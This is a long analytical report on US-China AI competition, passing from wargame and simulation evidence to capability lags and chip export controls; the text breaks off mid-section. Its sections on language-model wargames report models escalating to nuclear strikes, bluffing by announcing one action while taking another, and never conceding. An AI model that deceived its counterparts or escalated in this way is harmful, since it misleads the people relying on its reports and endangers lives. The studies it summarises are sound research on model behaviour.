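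Nearly all the statistics about arms races that became wars come from before 1945 or from states without nuclear weapons, and there have been almost no wars between major powers since then. *Rethinking the Bomb* (2019) argues that research on nuclear policy faces severe methodological problems and that the moral stakes make scholarship hard to separate from advocacy. The Cold War is probably the better guide for AI rivals with nuclear weapons, but it is a single case, and because the Soviet government collapsed, it doesn't show how a longer rivalry would have gone.

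The older studies also depended on countable arms. Nioutsikos, in work on military build-ups between Greece and Turkey, argues that figures alone cannot identify an arms race. AI makes this problem much worse. China announced a 7.2 per cent increase in its defence budget each year from 2023 to 2025. That is just below Diehl's threshold of 8 per cent, so on official figures the United States and China would not count as racing. Outsiders doubt those figures, and most spending on frontier AI comes from companies and never appears in a defence budget.

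Treaties also depended on what each side could count. The 1972 US-Soviet agreement limited missile silos but not warheads, partly because satellites could see the silos but not how many warheads each missile carried. Similarly, satellites can see data centres but not the models inside them.

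## Simulated races and crises, with people and with language models

No past arms race involved AI, but organisers can simulate an AI race as often as they like, with people or language models playing the leaders. They also write the rules, so a simulated race may turn out badly because of how rivals behave or because of how the game is scored.

### Intelligence Rising

Intelligence Rising is a role-playing game about a race to advanced AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 games played from September 2020 to July 2024, which took almost 200 hours in total. Most games had 8 to 12 players, who came from AI companies, insurers, think tanks, universities and training courses. Five larger games took place at effective altruism conferences, where many people already worry about AI. At least 39 of the games included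 players who worked on AI or its governance or were training to do so.

Two teams play the governments of the United States and China, and two play technology companies such as Microsoft and Tencent. Each turn covers about two years. Each team chooses two policy actions, which can be anything from a treaty proposal to a cyberattack, and decides where to spend its research effort. Teams commit to their choices before they learn what the others have done, and can keep their own choices secret. A facilitator then decides what happens, sometimes by rolling a die. Research moves the teams through four levels of technology. The highest is "radically transformative AI", which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. A team that deploys such a system rolls to find out whether it is safe.

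When research was public, the companies almost always ended up racing. They spent a lot of time telling governments how important safety was, then often neglected it themselves until the last moment or tried to get someone else to pay for it. In almost every game, the facilitator offered the team about to deploy the most advanced AI the option of waiting because of safety concerns, but no team ever took it. Ignorance is unlikely to explain this, since many of these players knew about the danger and some worked on it professionally.

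The rivals also tended to stay closely matched. Theft of models or research secrets was among the most common events in the games, and often more than one team reached the highest level of AI on the final turn. In quite a few games, the side about to lose attacked to stop the leader, and in a few someone used nuclear weapons. In about a third of the most recent games, China moved against Taiwan, mainly to get computer chips. Losing Taiwan's chips slowed American AI development but didn't stop it.

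Only a few games produced an agreement to slow down or to develop the technology jointly. After the teams signed, the facilitator could privately ask each one whether it would comply, and usually at least one team with a lot of research capacity chose to cheat. Negotiations in the last turns mostly failed for lack of time. The best results came when players recognised the problem early, built trust over several simulated years and agreed on strict verification. Pausing research before the highest level of AI also helped, although Gruetzemacher and colleagues call such caution "perhaps less realistic". These results support the hope that a slow takeoff gives rivals time to settle, although most groups had that time and did not settle.

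Building up cyber power also seemed to cause more instability than building up conventional forces, possibly because teams could do it in secret. That fits the bargaining models, in which hidden strength makes war more likely. A rivalry lasting decades would also include many elections. The American team faced one every two turns, and a change from a Democratic to a Republican president usually disrupted earlier agreements.

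The reliability of these findings is hard to judge because they rest on what three facilitators remembered. Gruetzemacher and colleagues therefore mostly say "often" or "in quite a few games" instead of giving rates. The facilitators filled in record forms for only 17 of the 43 games. They also designed the game, shared lessons with one another while running it and helped write the paper, all of which they acknowledge.

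Some findings follow almost directly from the game's rules. Its designers set it up so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early, and they made AI advance faster than they expected it to in reality. Asking each team in secret whether it wants to cheat also draws attention to that option. Most players came from Europe and North America, so the finding that "China" behaved more consistently than the United States is better evidence of how Westerners imagine China than of how the Chinese government behaves. Even the American players had trouble switching from playing one party's president to playing the other's.

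The simulation's known ending probably distorts behaviour the most. Players can be expected to stop holding back on the final turn, as in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a known last round. Governments in a real slow takeoff would usually not know when the race would end. The players' refusal to delay deployment is therefore good evidence about a race that people believe is about to end, and weaker evidence about the years before.

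### Exercises for officials

Other organisers use simulations to test how a government would respond to an AI crisis. The American research organisation RAND runs a series called Day After AGI (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly human-level AI). Players act as the US president's senior national security advisers and must recommend a response. RAND's Rich Girven counts 52 two-hour runs of nine scenarios, totalling more than 1,400 player hours. That works out at about 13 players per run. RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* now puts the number of simulations in the hundreds.

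Each scenario in the *Infinite Potential* series combines an immediate threat to American security with a sign of where AI is heading. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) report on one called "Two Moonshots", and Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) report on another called "Robot Insurgency". Participants in "Robot Insurgency" prioritized faster analysis of AI and cyber incidents, more resilient infrastructure and a detailed response plan written in advance.

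Officials elsewhere have played similar games. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet ministers facing a wave of cyberattacks by criminals exploiting a government-backed AI model. In Canada, the Centre for International Governance Innovation and the Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister, held a full-day exercise in spring 2025. The resulting report, *AI National Security Scenarios*, urges governments to start preparing for the most difficult scenarios immediately.

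These players are closer to real decision-makers than most of those in Intelligence Rising, but the RAND and European exercises put everyone on the same side. Such exercises can reveal that officials lack a plan or don't know whom to call. Because any rival exists only in the script, the exercises can't show whether two governments would provoke each other. The request for a plan written in advance is mildly encouraging for a slow takeoff, which would leave time to write one.

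### A race in the laboratory

In an experiment with simple rules, researchers can count exactly how often people take risks and tell which part of the situation people are responding to. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, pairs of participants repeatedly chose between Safe and Unsafe development. Safe moved a player one step forward, while Unsafe moved the player one and a half steps and gave a larger immediate reward, but added to the chance of a setback if that player won or tied. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each further round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last, so players could not plan around a known ending.

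The main analysis covers 338 people. The experimenters set the maximum risk of a setback at 10, 60 or 90 per cent, and a player's risk rose with how often they chose Unsafe. With a maximum of 60 per cent, for example, someone who chose Unsafe half the time had a 30 per cent risk.

The experimenters had predicted that people would be more careful when the maximum risk was higher. They found no significant difference between 60 and 90 per cent, and a separate measure of each person's attitude to risk didn't predict their choices either. These results fit poorly with the game models, in which behaviour depends heavily on the size of the risk. In the short races that Han and colleagues modelled, where carelessness gave the same speed advantage as in the experiment, careful behaviour prevails only when the risk is above about 78 per cent. Moving from 60 to 90 per cent should therefore have changed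 behaviour a good deal, although the payoffs in the experiment weren't identical to those in the model.

The rival's previous choice mattered more. If the rival had chosen Unsafe in the last round, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were roughly 1.8 times as high. People who started with Unsafe also tended to choose it more often later. Near-peers who watch each other closely could gradually become careless in this way, whatever they think of the danger.

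The effect in the experiment's title is less certain. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead lowered their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter, so players who were behind took more risks. This result was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. In the same estimates, the effect was reversed when a player had just chosen Unsafe and their rival had chosen Safe. The experimenters looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed, so another experiment needs to confirm them.

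A setback in this game hurt only the player who took the risk, whereas an AI disaster could hurt everyone. The experiment therefore provides evidence about how one side's recklessness spreads to the other, but little about whether people would risk a shared catastrophe.

### Language models as leaders

Language models can play far more games than people can, and researchers can read the models' written reasons for each move. The best-known early study is *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), in which Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues put models in charge of invented countries. According to the summary in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), most models escalated, sometimes suddenly and with no reliable pattern, and some began arms races that in rare cases ended with nuclear weapons.

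*Human vs. Machine* (2024), by Max Lamparth and colleagues, compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China, with two rounds of decisions and no nuclear options. The models and the people agreed on about half of the 21 possible actions. Their differences depended on which model was playing and how it was instructed. For example, the models' aggressiveness changed depending on whether they wrote out a discussion among the players or only listed the team's actions. The simulated discussions contained little real exchange, and the models couldn't reproduce the effect of a player's background or preferences.

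Later papers sometimes oversimplify this by saying that models are much more aggressive than experts. The models of 2024 are long out of date, and both studies are now mainly useful for their designs. *Human vs. Machine* is still unusual in having people and models play the same game.

### Nuclear crises between three models

Kenneth Payne, a strategy specialist at King's College London, published a much more detailed study, *AI Arms and Influence*, in February 2026. He had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear-armed states. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21. The states loosely resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One had better technology and about 1,900 warheads, and the other had a much larger army and about 350 warheads.

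In every turn, a model first assessed the situation and predicted its rival's next move. It then announced an intended action and separately chose its actual one, so it could bluff. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from a ladder of 30 actions. Eight were concessions, from symbolic gestures to complete surrender, and one returned all forces to their original positions. The rest escalated from diplomatic, economic and conventional military pressure, through nuclear threats and limited nuclear strikes, to an attack on the enemy's capital and population centres. The models saw descriptions of the actions but not the numbers Payne used to rank them.

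The simulation also included accidents. An action at the nuclear level had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of escalating by one to three steps, and only the side that took the action learned that the escalation was unintended.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached limited nuclear use or higher | 86% of games | 79% | 64% |
| Reached a strategic nuclear threat or higher | 64% | 29% | 36% |
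| Reached all-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14%, only by accident |
| Won without a deadline | 6 of 6 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Won with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 3 of 8 | 6 of 8 |

Payne reports that at least one side used nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games, or 20 of the 21. That may be slightly too high, because the category starts at a limited nuclear strike but also includes two higher steps that are only threats, and it counts moves that reached this level by accident. Payne mentions three occasions when a model made such a threat before anyone had used a nuclear weapon. Even if those were three separate games in which no strike followed, at least one side still used nuclear weapons in 17 of the 21.

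No model chose any of the eight concessions. The mildest action taken was to return all forces to their original positions, which made up about 7 per cent of choices. Threats also did little to make a rival back off. After a nuclear-level move, the other side de-escalated only a quarter of the time. The models' announcements were also unreliable, especially when the stakes rose. Claude did roughly what it had announced in 84 per cent of low-level moves, but went further than announced in 60 to 70 per cent of more serious ones.

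### What a deadline changed

Nine games had no deadline apart from a limit of 40 turns, and twelve had to end within 12 to 20 turns. GPT-5.2's behavior differed most between the two kinds of game. Without a deadline, it lost all four games against other models and rarely approached nuclear use. With a deadline, it won six of eight games and reached the level of limited nuclear use in all eight. In one game about the survival of its government, it showed restraint for 18 turns and then chose a series of tactical nuclear strikes, which it described as "strictly limited to military targets". An accident turned the strikes into all-out war.

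These numbers are small enough that, if deadlines had no effect, chance would produce a gap as large as GPT-5.2's about 6 per cent of the time. The games with deadlines also had more frightening stories. In one, the models were told that whoever struck first would probably survive and whoever hesitated would face annihilation. Payne recognises that the design can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the rest of the scenario.

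If deadlines do matter, a slow takeoff should be less dangerous than a sprint as long as neither side expects a final round. The one game in which GPT-5.2 played a copy of itself gives some support for a long, tense peace. It had no deadline and lasted all 40 turns, and neither side went further than announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons, even though one was slowly losing ground. When Claude played a copy of itself, also without a deadline, the game ended in seven turns, so an even match led to opposite results depending on the model.

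### How the rules rewarded escalation

The scoring explains much of this. In each turn, the side that chose the higher action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a side that gained enough territory won outright. A side that conceded therefore lost territory unless its rival conceded just as much, and the game could not end in a compromise that both sides preferred to fighting. Even strategic nuclear strikes could bring victory, as they did in two games that ended exactly at the deadline.

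The instructions also discouraged concessions. In one scenario, allies would desert a leader who backed down. In another, the loser faced imprisonment or execution, and the text mentioned the taboo on nuclear weapons only to add that "all options must be considered". A player who took these instructions seriously would have had little reason to concede, so the fact that no model conceded anything is weaker evidence about the models than it first appears.

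Payne replies to a related objection, that the Cold War setting determined how the models behaved. Different models played very differently in the same setting, he argues, so it can't have determined the outcome by itself. This is a fair point, and it also applies to the scoring, since GPT-5.2 accepted defeat several times when it could have escalated. But it only shows that the models responded differently to a push towards escalation. Measuring the strength of that push would require running the same games with a reward for ending the crisis peacefully or a heavy loss for both sides after any nuclear strike.

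### Newer models and other questions

Jensen and colleagues used a very different method, and nuclear strikes were much rarer. Their benchmark, published in August 2026 by the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI, includes 76 scenarios about nuclear escalation. Eight American and Chinese models advised a real country, recommending no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or a nuclear strike. The models included GPT-5.2 and newer versions of Claude and Gemini than Payne used. Each scenario was a single question with no score and no opponent, and every model answered every version five times.

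Between 8 and 23 per cent of answers, depending on the model, recommended a nuclear threat or strike. Nearly all of these were threats. Gemini recommended strikes most often, in 1.9 per cent of its answers, but it also recommended no escalation most often, in 58 per cent.

A low strike rate on a single question can still mean a large risk over a long crisis. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, or about 31 decisions across both sides. If each decision had a 1.9 per cent chance of being a nuclear strike, a game would have about a 45 per cent chance of at least one. That is still far below Payne's result, so either the models became more aggressive as a crisis went on or the scoring made them more aggressive. The newer models may also account for some of the difference.

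The answers were also unstable. Only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts got the same answer in all five runs. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea, and three chose them more often when the researchers added that the country's survival was at stake and mentioned a nuclear strike as a possibility. Other researchers, cited by Jensen and colleagues, found that rewording a crisis changed models' decisions, and that some models recommended nuclear strikes much less often when reasoning in Japanese than in English.

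If wording can make models more aggressive, it should also be able to make them calmer. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) treats escalation as something users can reduce this way, without building a new model. Success would help a careful government, but it would also mean that a model's restraint depends on whoever writes its instructions. An official who wanted support for a tough policy could get it by changing a few sentences or asking again.

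None of this shows what a state would do if a model advised it. In Payne's games the model acted as the leader, with no generals to object, no allies to consult and no staff to check its facts. Governments that use language models in military work mostly give them narrower jobs. A more realistic experiment would give some officials a model's advice during an exercise and compare their decisions with those of officials who had none. The existing studies are better evidence of what models advise than of how the advice affects decisions. They suggest that an adviser should ask a model the same question several times, in different words, before trusting the answer.

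### Whether people and models err in the same direction

The people and the models both hid their intentions, tended to answer aggression with aggression, and became more dangerous near the end of a game. In Intelligence Rising, the side about to lose often attacked, as GPT-5.2 did in Payne's games with deadlines. But the models were trained on human writing, including decades of Cold War strategy, and may be repeating what people have written about crises, so their behavior isn't an independent check on how people behave in them.

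Human players and Payne's models differed most clearly in their concessions and use of nuclear weapons. People playing Intelligence Rising sometimes reached agreements or paused their research, and they used nuclear weapons in only a few of the 43 games. Payne's models never conceded anything and used nuclear weapons in most of their games. But everyone can lose in Intelligence Rising, so players could benefit from cooperating, whereas Payne's game always had a winner. *Human vs. Machine*, which gave people and models the same rules, found that models acted like people in some ways and differently in others, and that this varied by model. So far the evidence doesn't show that models are generally more aggressive than people in the same position.

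Human players and language models are probably both more willing to use force than real leaders, because neither suffers the consequences of a simulated war. Payne suggests that the taboo on nuclear weapons may depend partly on fear, which the leaders in the Cuban missile crisis felt. He also considers the less comforting possibility that real leaders have never faced enough pressure to break the taboo.

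On safety, Intelligence Rising could instead understate how willing real developers would be to deploy unsafe systems. Its players had no investors, salaries or elections at stake, and many had come because they cared about the danger, but they still raced and decided to deploy unsafe systems. People running real companies have much more to gain from being first, though they also have to worry about customers, courts and reputations.

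## How far apart the rivals are and whether the gap lasts

A slow takeoff doesn't guarantee that rivals will stay close enough for a long, even contest. A country six months behind may be almost level with the leader or far too weak to compete, depending on how fast AI is improving.

### What a lag is worth

If capability doubles every T months, a rival L months behind is weaker by a factor of 2^(L/T).

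| Lag | Capability doubles every 12 months | Every 4 months | Every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.2 times weaker | 1.7 | 8 |
| 6 months | 1.4 | 2.8 | 64 |
| 12 months | 2 | 8 | 4,096 |

Two countries that stay six months apart could still go from near-equality to a 64-fold gap if both speed up. This is the simplest reason to expect parity in a slow takeoff and a clear winner in a fast one.

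The formula doesn't specify what is doubling. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimated in 2024 that the computing power used to train frontier models was growing four- to fivefold a year. At that rate, a developer six months behind has a little under half the leader's computing power. Epoch also estimated that better algorithms were cutting the computing power needed for a given result by roughly two-thirds a year. With both counted, a six-month lead is equivalent to having nearly four times the computing power. Neither estimate measures how much better the leader's model is at a particular task, such as designing a drone.

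The formula also doesn't cover the step from a good model to a stronger military. Suppose American models are six months ahead, but the US armed forces take five years to put a new model into service and China's take three. China would then field each generation of military AI 18 months before the United States did.

Nobody knows how large a lead would be decisive. A small one might be enough for a team looking for flaws in a rival's network, if it finds one the defenders missed. A 64-fold lead might not be enough against a country with well-hidden nuclear missiles.

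### Why a slow takeoff could still produce a winner

Kaj Sotala, who writes about AI risk, argued in 2016 that capability can rise smoothly and still cross a threshold beyond which its holder can win, so a decisive strategic advantage doesn't require a sudden jump. That seems right, but the leader also needs enough time to use its advantage before its rival crosses the threshold too.

Daniel Kokotajlo argued in 2019 that during the Industrial Revolution and after it, a country 30 years ahead of everyone else in technology could have conquered the world. If AI makes progress 10 to 100 times as fast, a lead of four months to three years should be enough. Companies often have leads of that size, so he put the chance of a decisive lead in a slow takeoff at 30 per cent or more.

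Kokotajlo later withdrew the argument. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage), he explains that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If a leader has 30 ideas that its rival lacks and the rival gains 10 a year, the leader is three years ahead. If general progress speeds up tenfold, the rival gains 100 ideas a year, and the same 30 ideas give a lead of less than four months. To stay three years ahead, the leader would need 300 secret ideas.

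If most progress comes from discoveries that everyone can use, the lag (L) shrinks along with the doubling time (T), although the lag formula treats them as independent. A six-month lag when capability doubles every year becomes a two-week lag when it doubles every month, and the leader is 1.4 times as capable as the rival in both cases. L stays at six months, and the leader becomes 64 times as capable, only if each side makes its own progress in secret. Kokotajlo compares that case to two identical cars accelerating onto a motorway three seconds apart, where the distance between them grows while the time gap stays the same.

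The disagreement about parity is largely about how much of the progress is shared. Kokotajlo still thinks that a single company with 30 per cent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably have enough for a decisive advantage. He also reports that Paul Christiano, whose doubts were about companies, accepts that a major power could pull far enough ahead to win a war easily.

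Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) examines how a country could become dominant without war. Today's economies grow at roughly steady rates, so a country eight times as large as another stays eight times as large. If AI and robots can do all the work, a country can turn output directly into more labour, and larger economies may grow faster. The essay illustrates this with an equation in which the growth rate is proportional to output: Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is starting output, t is time and k is a constant.

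For example, suppose two economies start at 60 and 40 and don't trade. When the larger one reaches 600, the smaller has reached only 100. When the larger reaches 6,000, the smaller is at about 118, less than 2 per cent of the total, even though neither side has invented anything that the other lacks.

Trade changes the result, because countries that trade grow as a bloc. The United States has about a quarter of world output, so the other three-quarters could outgrow it by trading with one another. Forethought thinks a lead in AI could raise the American share above half, much as Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. Even then, the leader would have to stop its technology from spreading, although its own companies would want to sell it. Forethought tentatively concludes that one country could outgrow the rest only with a large, coordinated effort to prevent that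 spread. It thinks the United States and its allies would most likely do this by extending today's chip export controls.

One reply in the online discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* questions whether the leader would need to try so hard to protect its secrets. Spying, leaking and hiring away staff happen at human speed. If a country's progress became 100 times as fast, its secrets wouldn't escape at the same increased rate, so the rival would fall further behind even with the usual number of spies. Kokotajlo takes this seriously but isn't sure it outweighs the shrinking of leads.

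A lead in using AI could also last longer than a lead in AI models. A follower that copies the best AI model still needs the chips, electricity and customers to use it on the same scale. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) sets out conditions under which an early lead reinforces itself. A post of the same name describes a model in which a leader and a follower compete in AI capability, deployment across the economy and computing infrastructure. In this model, an intelligence explosion produces a runaway lead, but other mechanisms can too.

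The boldest military claim comes from Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay series, Situational Awareness. It compares a lead of one to three years in superintelligence to the American-led coalition's lead in the Gulf War of 1991, when the coalition's weapons were 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's. The coalition lost 31 tanks and destroyed more than 3,000. Aschenbrenner expects AI to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, so a lead of two or three years would be worth 20 or 30. By the same conversion, seven months would be worth about six years, a useful lead but much smaller than the coalition's. He adds that a lead of only months could be decisive if AI improved explosively, even against a nuclear power, because AI could find missile submarines or run swarms of tiny drones to sabotage warheads. James Fearon's objection that nobody can rehearse a disarming strike applies here,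 and the Gulf War doesn't answer it because Iraq had no nuclear weapons.

### Why a follower can keep up

A follower can copy what the leader had to discover, sometimes just from knowing that a method works. When OpenAI announced its reasoning model o1 in September 2024, it published a graph showing that the model did better when it spent more computing power on each answer. Forethought argues that the announcement alone made similar systems much easier to build. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, about four months later.

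Followers can also catch up by stealing a leader's models. A thief who took a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, could run the model without having to train it. Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that security at American AI companies was so poor that China could trivially infiltrate them. He believes that a lead could be decisive, and that the United States was about to give its lead away.

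Some developers publish their models' weights, so anyone can download the models, study them and build on them. Aschenbrenner notes that the Chinese model Yi-34B had essentially the same architecture as Llama 2, an open model from the American company Meta.

Diminishing returns help the follower too. Suppose each advance doubles capability but takes the leader longer to find, first 6 months, then 12, then 24, while the follower always needs 6 months to copy it. The leader goes from being 2 times as capable as the follower to 1.4 times and then 1.2 times, even though the lag stays the same. If AI made discovery easier instead, the same lag would produce a growing gap in capability.

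Physical limits hold back even a leader with excellent software. Most of the world's factories and skilled manual workers are outside the United States, so Forethought expects American AI systems to direct much of their manufacturing abroad. Other countries would then have the new robots and know how to build them. China also has an advantage in electricity. Aschenbrenner estimated in 2024 that China had added about as much generating capacity in a decade as the United States has in total. He also thought that China's older chipmaking methods were good enough for AI, and that Huawei's chips gave perhaps a third to a half of the performance of Nvidia's for the same money.

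A follower that only copies can catch up but not take the lead. If China could only copy, its lag would settle at however long copying takes. But China seems able to do more than copy. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) reports that about 37 per cent of the world's top AI researchers work for Chinese organisations and 32 per cent for American ones. It projects that China-based researchers could outnumber US-based ones by two to one by 2028 if the ten-year trend continues. CFR also credits China with nearly 70 per cent of AI patents granted in 2024 and 2025, though the number of patents is weak evidence of their quality.

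### How large the gap is

Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from 4 to 14 months. Epoch combines results from many benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks, into one score, then counts the months between the first American model to reach a given score and the first Chinese one. If capability doubled every four months, a seven-month lag would mean the leader was about 3.4 times as capable as the follower.

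In October 2025, Epoch also estimated that open models lagged the best models of any kind by about three months on average. That estimate is not a measure of China's lag, because American companies such as Meta and OpenAI have released open models, and Chinese companies such as Alibaba keep some of their best models closed.

Tests that rely on people's preferences make the gap look smaller. Stanford University's AI Index for 2025 used ratings from a website where visitors pick the better of two anonymous answers. The top American model's rating was 9.3 per cent above the top Chinese model's in January 2024, but only 1.7 per cent above in February 2025. A 1.7 per cent lead on that site's scale means visitors preferred the American model's answer about 53 times in 100. But two chatbots can give equally pleasing answers to everyday questions and still differ greatly in their ability to find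 a flaw in a large program.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found a wider gap on harder work. In September 2025 it tested three DeepSeek models and four American ones on 19 benchmarks, and the best American model solved over 20 per cent more of the software engineering and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model. This is weaker evidence about China as a whole, because the evaluators work for one of the rivals and DeepSeek is only one Chinese company. But hard cyber tasks matter more for military purposes than conversation does, so I expect a larger gap there than the chatbot ratings suggest.

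These tests cover only released models, so they understate the gap when a leading developer keeps its best system for internal use. They also understate it when a follower trains its models towards well-known benchmarks. Any of these figures can move by months when one company releases a new model.

The gap in computing power is much wider. A 2025 Epoch survey of about 500 AI supercomputers found roughly 75 per cent of their total performance in the United States and 15 per cent in China. The survey covered perhaps a tenth to a fifth of the world's total. It counted machines by location, so a Chinese company renting chips in Malaysia would not have added to China's share.

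### Copying models through their outputs

A developer can train its model on a better model's answers, a method called distillation. Forethought notes that any company selling access to its AI gives foreign rivals the chance to do this. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. It attributed only about 150,000 of those exchanges to DeepSeek.

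Anthropic has both commercial and political reasons to press the accusation, since it competes with the Chinese developers and argues that democracies should build the most capable systems first. The number of exchanges also doesn't show how much the Chinese models gained from them. According to Forethought, DeepSeek improved on the American training methods it copied, so distillation can't account for all of its progress.

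If distillation explains much of China's position, American companies could widen the gap by detecting and blocking it, but they would have to do so while selling the same answers to millions of other customers. A Chinese developer cut off from Claude could also switch to another company's model, so one careless company could undo the others' efforts.

### Chip controls

The US government's main way of widening the gap is to restrict China's access to advanced chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that licenses sensitive exports, has been expanding these controls since October 2022, but the government has also loosened some restrictions. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that the Biden administration had issued that January. BIS's *Revision to License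 Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made it easier to sell Nvidia's H200 chip and its equivalents to China. Since January 2026, BIS has considered these sales case by case instead of presuming that it would refuse them.

Chinese companies could also rent computing power in other countries. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), announced on 16 November, is meant to stop this. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if they know it will provide significant computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. They also need one to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion, unless the chips are for American companies that meet reporting requirements. The rule also gives chip designers in restricted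 countries fewer ways to have advanced chips made abroad, and it formally abolishes the AI Diffusion Rule.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, gives the threshold for "significant" as 12 million units of processing performance at one data centre or across linked ones. That is about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to a TechCrunch conversion quoted in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Running at 40 per cent of their maximum speed, 750 H100s would take more than two years to do the computation that Epoch estimates was used to train GPT-4, a 2023 model. The limit therefore allows ordinary business use but is too low for training a frontier model.

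Enforcing the limit will be harder than setting it. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what a shopper or social media user sees next, so data centre operators will have to know who owns their customers and what those customers are doing with the chips. Inspectors of an AI treaty would face the same problem.

The rule could matter a lot if it works. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that overseas rental would supply nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027, and smuggling another 7 per cent, according to Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash*. Losing both would leave China with about 60 per cent of the computing power it would otherwise have had. If its supply doubles every year, that loss would set China back about nine months. Losing only half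 of the rented share would set it back about three months. The delay to Chinese models could be shorter, because companies can give their remaining chips to the most important work.

Export controls also give China a stronger reason to make its own chips, so they may widen the gap for some years and narrow it later. That is a drawback for a country that expects a slow takeoff, because the race could still be under way when the gap narrows.

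### Beijing's response

China has threatened more retaliation than it has carried out. The state-run Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports that on 17 November the Commerce Ministry promised countermeasures if Washington persisted. The Foreign Ministry called the rule economic coercion. A week later, after a summit between the two presidents, the Commerce Ministry extended its suspension of a ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, when it could easily have retaliated by letting the ban return.

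China produces 99 per cent of the world's primary low-purity gallium, one of the minerals used in chips, satellites and military equipment. The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026) reports that Chinese export controls helped force Washington to back down in the trade war of 2025. American chip controls therefore depend partly on how much disruption the United States will accept in return.

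The truce is short, with the mineral suspension ending on 27 January 2027. China's suspension of export controls on 16 American entities lasts two months from 10 November, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities for two months* (2026). The United States has delayed its Affiliates Rule until 10 January, according to DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026). The rule would extend trade restrictions to companies at least half-owned by firms already under them. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies have until mid-February to get their licences. Beijing must decide whether to renew its side of the truce before it knows how strictly Washington will enforce the new rule.

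### Whether progress still counts as slow

Christiano's definition of a slow takeoff requires the world economy to double in four years, which has not happened yet. Forethought notes that countries have recently doubled their output about every 30 years.

AI models are improving much faster than the economy is growing. Epoch's 2024 estimates imply that effective compute, which combines computing power with algorithmic improvements, doubles about every three months, although this is an input to AI and doesn't measure what it can do. At that rate, a seven-month lag means having between four and five times less effective compute. The doubling time would have to fall to about two months for the same lag to mean a factor of 10, and to about one month for a factor of 100. That could happen if AI took over most AI research, provided the lag didn't shrink at the same time.

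Progress is still slow enough for rivals to see each advance, and they have usually matched it within about a year. Even a takeoff this slow could take only a few years. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* discusses a model by the researcher Tom Davidson in which AI goes from being able to do 20 per cent of the world's jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years. Significantly superhuman systems follow within another year. A takeoff like that would give China time to copy several generations of American models, but it would fit inside a single presidential term.

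## Safety practice under competition, 2025 and 2026

American AI companies are only a few months apart, and the best Chinese models are not much further behind. In *Racing to the Precipice* and similar game-theory models, developers this close together cut back on safety. The companies' behavior in 2025 and 2026 only partly matched this pattern. They rewrote their safety policies to allow for what rivals might do, but several later stopped or delayed work on their most capable models.

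Neither fact shows whether competition has made companies less careful than they would have been without it. A company may loosen a rule because the rule was badly designed, and a company that pauses for six weeks might have paused for six months if it had no close competitor.

### Safety rules that depend on rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out which safeguards the company requires as its models become more dangerous. It covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. A model has "High" capability if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm (thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage), and "Critical" capability if it creates a new kind of threat. OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a High model and while it is still developing a Critical one.

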